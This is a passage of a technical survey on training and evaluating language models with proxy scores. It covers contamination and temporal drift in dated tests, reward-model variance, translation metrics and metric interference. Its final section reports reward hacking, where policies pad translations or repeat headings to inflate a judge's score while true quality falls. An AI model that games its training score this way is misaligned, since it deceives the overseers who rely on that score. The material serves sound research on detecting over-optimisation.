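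The choice of questions can also give away answers. Consider a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a backtest in 2025 uses only settled questions and includes this one, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing dataset had settled early in this way and needed no forecasting. Questions written from news reports have a similar fault. One was about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened.

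### What the evaluator remembers

A document that the policy was not trained on can still produce a misleading score if the evaluator was trained on it. Gurung and Lapata's evaluator is a frozen copy of the starting policy, so the same training cutoff applies to both. If the evaluator had memorised a novel, it could predict the next chapter well without a plan, so even an excellent plan could improve the prediction only slightly. But a plan with little detail might earn a high reward if it mentioned a name that triggered the evaluator's memory of the passage. One check would be to score the same plans again with a model released before the novel was published.

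A judge model trained on a paper may favour research plans that resemble the published method and mark down a different plan that would have worked as well. Goel and colleagues' rubrics already draw on the paper, so the judge's memory of it adds less bias there than it would if the judge were asked only which plan is better. Human experts can have the same bias if they recognise the paper. Forecasts of settled events avoid it, because a program can compare them with the outcomes without any knowledge of the subject.

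### Newer documents differ in other ways

If training helps less on new documents than on old ones, the policy may have recalled the old ones. But the new documents also have different subjects and vocabulary, and they may be harder. The gradual change in what people write about, and how, is called temporal drift.

Research on membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, shows that drift between old and new texts is easily mistaken for a model's memory of the old ones. To test such methods, researchers often use old texts as examples that were in the training data and new texts as examples that weren't. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes simple programs that classify the texts without using the model at all. They beat the best published results on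 all eight datasets tested. On one set of Wikipedia articles, from before 2017 and after 2023, a program that counts words identified 94.7% of the older texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, compared with 43.2% identified by the best method that did use the model.

Their result for books is directly relevant to novels. A word-counting program distinguished passages in older books from passages in books published since 2023 with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the best detector that used the model. The program still reached 0.80 on authors it had not trained on, so character names and personal style don't fully explain its performance.

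A gap of one month leaves much less to detect, but some differences remain. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", a model released in March, or a label for final versions at a conference with a March deadline. But a program that classified papers by their words could identify only 2.7% of the February papers while mistaking 1% of the March papers for February ones.

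Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the effect on real detectors. They used models trained on a public dataset, so they knew which texts were in the training data. When the detectors had to distinguish Wikipedia articles in the training data from unseen articles from the same period, the best one had an AUC of 0.58 for the largest model. When the unseen articles were replaced with ones written since August 2023, the AUC rose to 0.80. The model had not been trained on either set of unseen articles, so the increase came from drift.

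Later articles share fewer phrases with the training data. On average, 13.9% of the seven-word sequences in the newer articles also appeared in the training data. For articles from the original period that were not used in training, Duan and colleagues give 39.3% in one passage and 32.5% in another, but the drop is large either way. This affects any score based on perplexity, because unfamiliar phrases make a chapter harder to predict, however good its plan is. If a program can distinguish old texts from new ones, that shows only that they differ, and the new ones may not be harder to plan or judge.

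Researchers have looked for patterns over time that would separate recall from drift. *InteractBench* (2026) splits a set of programming problems at different years and looks for a sudden drop in scores. The scores of six models changed gradually, which is evidence against the models having memorised one large block of problems. A sharp fall at a model's own cutoff would be hard to explain by drift, since the world doesn't change on the dates when developers stop collecting data. But recall can also fade gradually, because people go on discussing a document online for months after it appears, and the last documents before a cutoff have had little time to be copied and reviewed.

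The pattern also depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found very different trends across the cutoff for fill-in-the-blank questions and questions rewritten by a language model, even though both came from the same documents. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a known drop after the cutoff, removed the drop. The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't read the older material.

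Shi and colleagues controlled for drift by matching a group of documents outside OLMo 2's training data with a similar group inside it. They took the outside documents from the same sources as the training data and discarded any with 20% or more of their 13-word sequences in that data. They then searched the training data for documents of about the same length, with similar vocabulary and, where known, similar dates. For academic papers, the average dates of the two groups were 14 and 15 December 2022. For sources that OLMo 2's developers had filtered for quality, they also matched the groups on quality.

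After the matching, a word-counting program had an average AUC of 0.50, as expected if the groups don't differ in vocabulary. The best of 18 real detectors reached 0.68, so training does have a detectable effect, but it is too weak to show whether a model has read a given document. When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, the detectors' scores changed by up to 0.42, some up and some down. On mathematical web pages, a detector based on perplexity gained 0.29 and one that also allows for how well a text compresses lost 0.31, so no fixed correction for drift would have worked for both.

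Developers who compare old and new novels can match them by genre, length and vocabulary, but not by date, because the comparison depends on the dates being different. The best they can do is use books published shortly before and shortly after the cutoff. This keeps drift small, but these are also the books for which it is hardest to tell which side of the cutoff they fall on.

### An invented example

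Suppose reinforcement learning raises the scores of model A's plans by 12 points on documents from before its training cutoff and by 5 points on documents from after it. The 7-point difference could come from recall, which helps only with the older documents, or from drift, if plans for the newer documents are harder to improve.

A second model can help to decide whether recall or drift explains A's smaller gain on the new documents. Model B has a later cutoff, and its pretraining data include both sets. The developers give it the same training and tests as A. B should gain about equally on both sets if recall is the explanation, and less on the new set if drift is.

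| | Gain on old documents | Gain on new documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which has read only the old set | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Model B, if recall explains A's result | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Model B, if drift explains A's result | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Subtracting B's difference from A's gives an estimate of how much recall contributed:

$$D=(g_A^{\text{old}}-g_A^{\text{new}})-(g_B^{\text{old}}-g_B^{\text{new}})$$

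Here $g$ is each model's gain on each set. The estimate is $7-1=6$ points in the first case and $7-6=1$ point in the second.

The estimate is noisy because it combines four gains. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, $D$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{4\times2^2}=4$ points. An estimate of 6 then has a 95% range from about −2 to 14, so it is consistent with no recall. With four times as many documents, the range would shrink to about 2 to 10.

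B may also have memorized the new documents less well than the old ones, since people had less time to copy and discuss them online before B's cutoff. Part of B's difference would then come from recall, and $D$ would be too low. Subtraction also assumes that drift affects both models equally, which is doubtful if one is much more capable. A third model, trained before either set was published, would provide a further check, because recall could not explain any difference in its gains between the two sets. Some of A's 5-point gain on new documents could also come from format rather than better planning.

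### How long a dated test lasts, and what could replace it

A test set of new documents goes out of date when the next models appear, so a score on it is meaningful only if the model's date is also given. The training data of Claude Opus 4.8, which has a stated cutoff of January 2026, could include all 30 of Gurung and Lapata's novels and all of Goel and colleagues' new preprints. Goel and colleagues also released their goals and rubrics, so a later model's training data might include the grading criteria as well as the papers. Li and colleagues deal with this by adding 200 questions every month, a few weeks after the month ends. This is practical for questions about market data but much harder for novels, which take time to choose and prepare.

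Generated material doesn't go out of date in this way. Tao and colleagues used newly generated logic puzzles, so any sign that a model had seen them had to come from their own training. But the puzzles have definite answers, and a generated story would test planning for generated fiction, which may have little in common with fiction written by people.

Unpublished documents are a better match. A novelist's manuscript or a laboratory's internal research plan can't be in the training data if nobody has put it online or sent it to a service that trains on what users submit. But such documents are scarce, and the people willing to share them may not be typical. Outsiders also can't check the results without seeing the documents, and sharing them makes a leak more likely.

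Developers can at least make it detectable if a test document later leaks into training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can work out how often an ordinary detector would wrongly report that a commercial model was trained on a document, because that would require retraining the model without the document. They propose adding a code, chosen at random from $N$ possibilities, before the document goes online. If the model wasn't trained on the code, the chance that it ranks the code among its $k$ most probable is at most $k/N$. For the top ten of a million codes, that is one in 100,000. The check detects only copies that contain the code, so if the document is a novel, it wouldn't reveal that the model was trained on a review of it.

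A third alternative is to use a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2. A developer can then search the entire collection for a passage instead of relying on a date. Older documents could serve as tests, and the developer could match dates, as Shi and colleagues did. Searching for exact phrases can still miss a plot summary that uses different wording. Results from an open model may also not carry over to a stronger model that memorizes more of its training data.

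### New documents for testing and for training

Testing on new documents keeps a model's memory of the text from inflating the result. Using new documents in training also keeps the score from rewarding recall, which matters most when the score favours the original text, as the next-chapter reward does.

Gurung and Lapata used recent books for both training and testing. Goel and colleagues trained one policy on preprints from 2024 and tested it on preprints from August and September 2025, which is easier because older preprints are plentiful. The policy may have spent some of its training learning to recall the 2024 preprints, but this couldn't help it with the new ones. If a policy trained on old documents improves on new ones, it has learned something that carries over. If it doesn't improve, the problem may be the training documents rather than the score.

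Developers can't test a policy on documents they used to train it. The same goes for documents they used to choose among saved versions of the policy, since the version that does best on those documents may do so partly by luck. Gurung and Lapata used their validation books to choose a version and kept the test books for the end.

The order of the training questions also matters for forecasts. If a model trains on a question about who won an election before one about who would win the primaries, the first question gives away much of the answer to the second. Training in date order, as Turtel and colleagues did, prevents this. Paleka and colleagues note that this order still doesn't prepare a model to forecast far ahead, because each question comes soon after the model has learned how the previous ones turned out.

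With only 30 suitable novels, every book used for training is one fewer for testing. Gurung and Lapata's split favoured training, which partly explains why their test covers only four books. One could instead train on older, obscure novels that the policy shows no sign of recalling, and keep all the new ones for the test. The policy might still recall some of the older novels during training, but the final comparison would cover all 30 new books.

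## Choosing the training score and a separate measure of success

Even on new documents, a result is only as good as the score it depends on. A developer can check a candidate score before training by having the policy write several texts for each of a sample of prompts and asking careful readers to grade them. The score should usually agree with the readers about which text for a prompt is better. It should also give those texts clearly different values, and give the same text nearly the same value each time. Scoring has to be affordable because a run may need a great many scores. The story-writing and experiment-planning runs in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* used on the order of 100,000 graded texts to reach their best results. Padding a text or writing it in the wrong language shouldn't raise its score.

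### Differences among texts for one prompt

Developers often test how well a score agrees with readers by pooling texts from many prompts, which can mislead because GRPO compares only texts written for the same prompt. Suppose readers grade four plans for an easy chapter at 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and four plans for a hard chapter at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The table shows three invented scores for these plans.

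| Score | Easy chapter | Hard chapter | Correlation with readers, all eight plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties within each chapter | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Reversed order | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Correct order, same average for both | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.27 |

The tied score has the highest correlation because it reflects which chapter is easier to plan, but every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing. Training on the reversed score would make the policy write worse plans. Only the score with a correlation of 0.27 would improve the policy.

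A score can also rank every text for a prompt correctly and still teach slowly, if it barely separates them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the separation by the variance of the score $r$ over the policy's texts for one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

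The time needed to raise average quality by a given amount has a proven lower bound proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the training scores among the model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Shrinking every difference between those scores tenfold cuts the variance a hundredfold and makes the bound about 4.6 times as long.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with a strong reward model standing in for true quality. They made one training score by compressing the true scores without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale. The compressed score ranked every pair of texts correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own texts correctly and had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Training on the compressed score raised true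 quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own texts. These correlations cover only a handful of scores, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In the first few passes, one reward model worked better than the true score, but with longer training the gains from reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

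These runs used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it, as GRPO does, would restore the size of compressed score differences but also amplify random errors. Small differences are therefore usable only if the score is very consistent.

High variance doesn't help if the ranking is wrong. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy that Razin and colleagues tried. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true quality. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several finished texts, but that training results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models. A developer should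 therefore test a score on texts from the policy it will train, rather than rely on a leaderboard.

### Advantage correlation

Advantage correlation measures how well a cheap score agrees with a trusted one about the texts for each prompt. Let $A_c$ and $A_t$ be a text's advantages under the cheap and the trusted score. If one update changes the probability of each text by roughly $\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)A_c(x,y)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, the average trusted score changes by

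$$\Delta J_t\approx\eta\,\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[A_c(x,y)\,A_t(x,y)\big].$$

Training on the cheap score should then raise the trusted one if their advantages tend to have the same sign. Dividing by the spread of each score and averaging over prompts gives the advantage correlation:

$$\rho=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{\mathbb E_y[A_cA_t\mid x]}{\sigma(A_c\mid x)\,\sigma(A_t\mid x)}\right]$$

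In the invented example, $\rho$ is 1 for the score with the correct order and −1 for the reversed one. It is undefined for the tied score because $\sigma(A_c\mid x)$ is zero. The formula removes the scale of the differences, so a developer needs to check their size separately.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* reports that a clean measurement takes about 1,000 texts with trusted scores. Its short-story experiment used 50 prompts with 16 stories each. Grading 1,000 research plans at the pace of Goel and colleagues' experts would take 375 hours, which is a lot of work for a preliminary check but far less than having experts score a whole training run.

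The correlation predicts training results only roughly. Among rubrics for the same judge, those with a higher correlation usually led to better stories according to the trusted score. Prompts containing graded examples could also reach high correlations, but the policy learned to exploit those prompts sooner. Later in training, the trusted score sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. The correlation describes the policy's current texts, which change during training, so it is measured repeatedly in some training runs.

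It also treats all errors alike, although a wrong score for a text the policy almost never generates has little effect on the update. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that an error's effect depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as the reward, and that some errors are harmless or even helpful. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, measures of reward-model quality that account for this were typically better at predicting performance after training.

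Noise in a judge's grades lowers their correlation with true quality, but averaging several grades reduces the noise. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly out of 100, its grades had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Suppose the true quality of the stories for one prompt has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5. A single grade then has a correlation of $3/\sqrt{3^2+4.5^2}=0.55$ with quality. The average of six independent grades has a correlation of 0.85 but costs six times as much.

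### Scoring translations without references

Machine translation is a good task for comparing scores because researchers have spent years building quality measures and checking them against professional translators. Some measures compare a translation with a human reference translation. chrF counts the character sequences the two share, while COMET and BLEURT use neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Quality estimation predicts a rating from only the source sentence and the translation, so it can score translations during training without a reference.

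He, Wang and colleagues were among the first to train on such a score, in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024). They used rejection fine-tuning: for each sentence, they kept whichever of eight translations had the highest estimated quality and trained the model on it. In three of the four main settings, the estimated quality kept rising while BLEURT eventually fell.

The estimator had weaknesses that a few test sentences could have revealed. It gave 2.84 to a correct English translation of a Chinese heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". Adding five invented tips about drinking responsibly raised the score to 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English. Such errors were rare early in training, but the high scores reinforced them until they spread.

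He and colleagues then excluded any translation that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length for its source. The table shows the effect on NLLB, an open translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged over four directions between English, Ukrainian and Czech.

| NLLB-200-1.3B | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the score | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Trained on estimated quality | 73.6 | 41.4 |
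| Same, with both checks | 79.3 | 65.9 |

The checks fixed the worst failures, though they wouldn't catch a fluent translation that invents facts. Professional translators compared another model's output before and after training with the checks. They rated the later output at least as good for 92.5% of sentences translated from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. These figures include ties, so they are better evidence that training did little damage than that it helped.

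In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) tested their score before training with it. The score is the average of two measures that need no reference. LaBSE turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. COMET-Kiwi, which was trained on professional translators' ratings, estimates the translation's quality. Across 5,060 translations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.53, so each added some information that the other lacked.

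The test used 50 sentences per language, with six translations of each: a human reference, four increasingly damaged versions and one piece of nonsense. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the quality ranking (1 is perfect). The last column shows the gain from later GRPO training, in points of chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts shared words.

| Language | LaBSE | COMET-Kiwi | Average of both | Gain for the 1.3B model |
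|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 0.892 | 0.866 | 0.885 | 5.03 |
| Basque | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 2.57 |
| Tibetan | 0.890 | 0.119 | 0.872 | 1.33 |
| Arabic | 0.923 | 0.937 | 0.964 | 0.68 |
| Yoruba | 0.942 | 0.813 | 0.929 | 0.12 |

The test showed that COMET-Kiwi was almost useless for Tibetan before any training with it. But it did not predict how much training would help. Arabic had the best test result of the 13 languages but one of the smaller gains. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains tend to be largest where the score discriminates best and the starting model is weakest, but their results for the larger model don't support this. The rank correlation between the test result and the gain works out at −0.16. The correlation between the model's starting score and its gain is +0.28, or +0.67 without Traditional Chinese, so the other languages tended to gain more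 where the model was already better.

The test was probably too easy. Training required ranking 12 similar translations from one model, which is much harder than telling a human translation from nonsense. A harder test would use translations sampled from the policy itself, as advantage correlation does.

Training without references still worked fairly well. The smaller model, with 600 million parameters, gained 1.7 points on average over the 13 languages, compared with 2.1 for three passes of fine-tuning on human translations of the same sentences. In a longer run on Tibetan, however, the scores of the 12 translations of each sentence became almost tied, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turned negligible differences into large updates. The model's chrF++ score fell from above 23 to below 2. Keeping the best saved version of the model avoided the damage.

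### When the same measure trains and judges

If a developer trains on a score and reports the same score as the result, a rise may mean only that the policy has learned to raise the score. Developers commonly guard against this by reporting a different measure. In the table for NLLB, COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18, so a developer who trained on estimated quality and reported only COMET would have missed the failure. He and colleagues suggest that COMET and the estimator both fail to detect translations in the wrong language. Most measures of this kind are also trained on human ratings from the same annual translation competition.

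Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, which occurs when the measure used to judge a system, or a related one, has already influenced the system's output. In one of the two cases they studied, neither of which involved reinforcement learning, they used quality estimators to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Each estimator gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Models trained on selected data scored higher than those trained on random data on almost all measures, but the scores couldn't show which selection was best.

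Interference was stronger when the researchers used a measure to choose among finished translations. Tower, a translation model, generated 20 candidates for each sentence, and the researchers kept the one that was closest to the others on average according to that measure. The table gives results for English to Chinese, where the effect was clearest.

| How Tower's translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF |
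|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 87.2 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 43.2 |
| By COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 39.8 |
| By BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 38.9 |

A COMET gain of this size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, yet chrF fell by more than three points. Between a large and a small version of Tower, COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences. Agreement fell to about 63% when one of the translations had been selected by its COMET score, and in most of the disagreements that translation scored higher on COMET and lower on chrF. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though by less. BLEURT and COMET have a correlation of 0.75 on individual sentences, presumably in part because they make some of the same errors.

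A translation with a lower chrF score isn't necessarily worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. But Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. In the 2024 translation competition, a version of Tower that used COMET to choose its output came first on automatic measures in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

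Reinforcement learning can produce a similar gap between automatic scores and human ratings. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained the translation model NLLB on scores from xCOMET, which can mark the errors within a translation. They compared giving one score per sentence with giving one per token. From English to German, scoring each token raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.3 and a newer version of COMET-Kiwi from 72.8 to 75.2. However, two professional translators who rated 200 sentences on a 100-point scale found no consistent difference (66.9 against 66.8 for one, and 56.1 against 57.6 for the other). With a stronger model and a newer test set of longer texts, human ratings were 2.3 points higher with token scores, so the method seems to help in some cases. xCOMET was also slow, taking about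 390 times as long per token as BLEU, a simple count of shared word sequences.

### Correcting the distorted measure

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction that estimates what COMET's score would be without interference and needs no human ratings. First, they collect translations chosen without COMET and score them with COMET and several other measures. They then train a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, to predict each translation's COMET score from the other scores. Finally, they use the forest to predict scores for the system affected by interference, and replace its COMET scores with these predictions. If COMET gives a translation a high score but the other measures give it average scores, the corrected score will be about average.

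The table shows how well each measure ranked the affected version of Tower against other systems. The figures are a form of pairwise accuracy that also compares the level of confidence in each ranking based on the measure's scores with the level based on human judgments. A figure of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Against all systems | Against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
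| COMET-Kiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, corrected with MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made no difference against all systems and only a small difference against the strongest. Switching to another neural measure was no better than keeping the distorted one. chrF did worst, even though its scores are the least closely related to COMET's. A second measure therefore has to be accurate as well as independent.

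Some other versions of the correction did better. One that used only measures with human references, and learned from every other system in the competition, reached 0.866. But a version that used only measures without references scored 0.820, below uncorrected COMET, so the correction is of little use to developers whose task has no reference answers. Its inputs are also partly distorted, because interference with COMET affects related measures.

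### People, other judges and later tasks

Asking human readers is the most direct way to check whether people find a text better, but small studies can miss real gains. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues had one bilingual reader per language compare translations of 50 sentences from before and after training. In Traditional Chinese, chrF++ had risen by 3.94 points, and the reader preferred the trained model 68% of the time and the original 8%. In Bengali, chrF++ had risen by 1.98 points, but the reader slightly preferred the original (31% against 20%). In Polish, the reader preferred the trained model 16 times and the original 19 times, with 15 ties. If readers truly favoured the trained model in 60% of decided pairs, a test with 35 such pairs would detect this only about 30% of the time.

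Larger gains are easier to confirm. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trained a translation model with a score designed to resist exploitation. Readers preferred this model's translation for 51% of sentences from English to Kannada and a comparison model's for 10%. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 24%.

Model judges can grade far more texts, but they are also subject to interference. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Tower's translations from Chinese to English, the average Prometheus grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Scores from a different judge, InstructScore, rose only from −6.07 to −5.99 (higher is better), so checking them would have shown that the gain was mostly specific to Prometheus. Judges often favour text from their own family of models, so the judge that measures success should come from a different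 family from both the policy and the training judge. A panel of several such judges can also be used to detect exploitation during training, though they may all favour long or polished text.

A downstream task tests whether the text is useful for its intended purpose. A developer could ask people to answer questions using only a translation, or have a writer turn a plan into a chapter. Jeong and colleagues ran this kind of test when they tried their notes with an assistant, and they found harm that the training score had not shown. But Ito and colleagues point out that question-answering tests depend on good questions, and that translating a text back into its original language depends on the quality of the reverse translation. Checks that compare an output with its source also miss verbosity and poor coherence, and they work poorly for stories, which have to add material that isn't in the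 prompt.

### Building a measure from about 80 ratings

For a new kind of writing, a developer may have no established measure and only a few human ratings. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a way to build a measure from these. A language model reads the task description and the rated examples, then proposes criteria for model judges to apply. The system adds suitable measures from a library of 48 existing ones and scores the rated texts with up to 30 candidates. It then combines the candidates by partial least squares, which chooses the weights $w$ that maximise

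$$\mathrm{cov}(Xw,\,y)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert=1,$$

where $X$ contains each text's scores, rescaled to have the same spread, and $y$ contains the human ratings. With this rescaling, the weights are proportional to each candidate's correlation with the ratings. Three candidates with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 would get weights in the ratio 4:3:1. The system keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, fits them again and drops any generated criterion whose weight is negative.

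Accuracy levelled off at about 80 ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the measure and the human ratings rank every pair of texts the same way and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The comparison is with a single judge given the instructions originally written for human raters.

| Task | Single judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Single judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
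|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Helpfulness in chat | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics beat the single judge in nine of the ten comparisons but failed on travel planning, which had only 37 training examples. With so many candidates, some will match the ratings by chance, so the same failure could happen to anyone with very few ratings. Even the best result, 0.382, means the measure agrees with people on about 69% of pairs, ignoring ties. These figures also pool texts from different prompts, so they don't show that the measure can separate several texts written for the same prompt.

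Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics to improve an airline customer-service agent. They built a measure from 25 tasks, using a program's checks of the outcomes in place of human ratings, and an optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score on that measure. Success on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimiser used the program's checks directly. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error. The experiment changed only the agent's instructions, and training a model's weights would optimise for the measure more strongly. The developer would then need new human ratings to judge the outcome, since the original 80 helped to define the score.

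## How models exploit the score they are trained on

A training score can keep rising after the texts stop improving, as it did with Jiang and colleagues' advertisements. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy score, the score used in training, without raising the quality it stands for. Over-optimisation means training past the point where real quality peaks. Detecting either requires a second, more trusted score for the same texts.

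### A rise followed by a fall

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and check smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling to seek high proxy scores. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Neither method used the gold score, so they could use it to measure how real quality changed.

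In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ be the distance from the starting model, and let the starting model's average gold score be 0. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's faults lower it. Each method has its own values for both. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the second, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

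If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n sampling, the peak is at $d=2$. The divergence there is 4, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 148 responses. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

True quality falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy changes. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never decline. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts to write texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may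 keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. Training a proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it did barely better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

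These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold score was itself a model's output. But Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same decline with human readers. As they optimised harder against their reward model, its predictions matched people's preferences less well, and eventually it gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less. The pattern also appears in methods such as DPO, which learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' second formula to these methods, using GPT-4's choices as the trusted measure.

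How far a policy can safely move depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, permitting more divergence doesn't raise the limit. Adding comparisons raises it slowly, since going from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the logarithm and increases the possible gain by only about 41%.

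The proof assumes that a reward model learns only about the responses in each comparison, but real reward models generalise to other responses. The predicted growth still fitted experiments well when they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted the starting model's responses in these experiments, so the fit is weaker evidence about long reinforcement learning runs.

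Training on rubrics produces the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, both graded answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

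Strictness alone would lower the stronger judge's scores throughout, but it wouldn't make them fall while the other judge's scores rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, but the repetitive headings and lists make this unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### A judge that gives credit too easily

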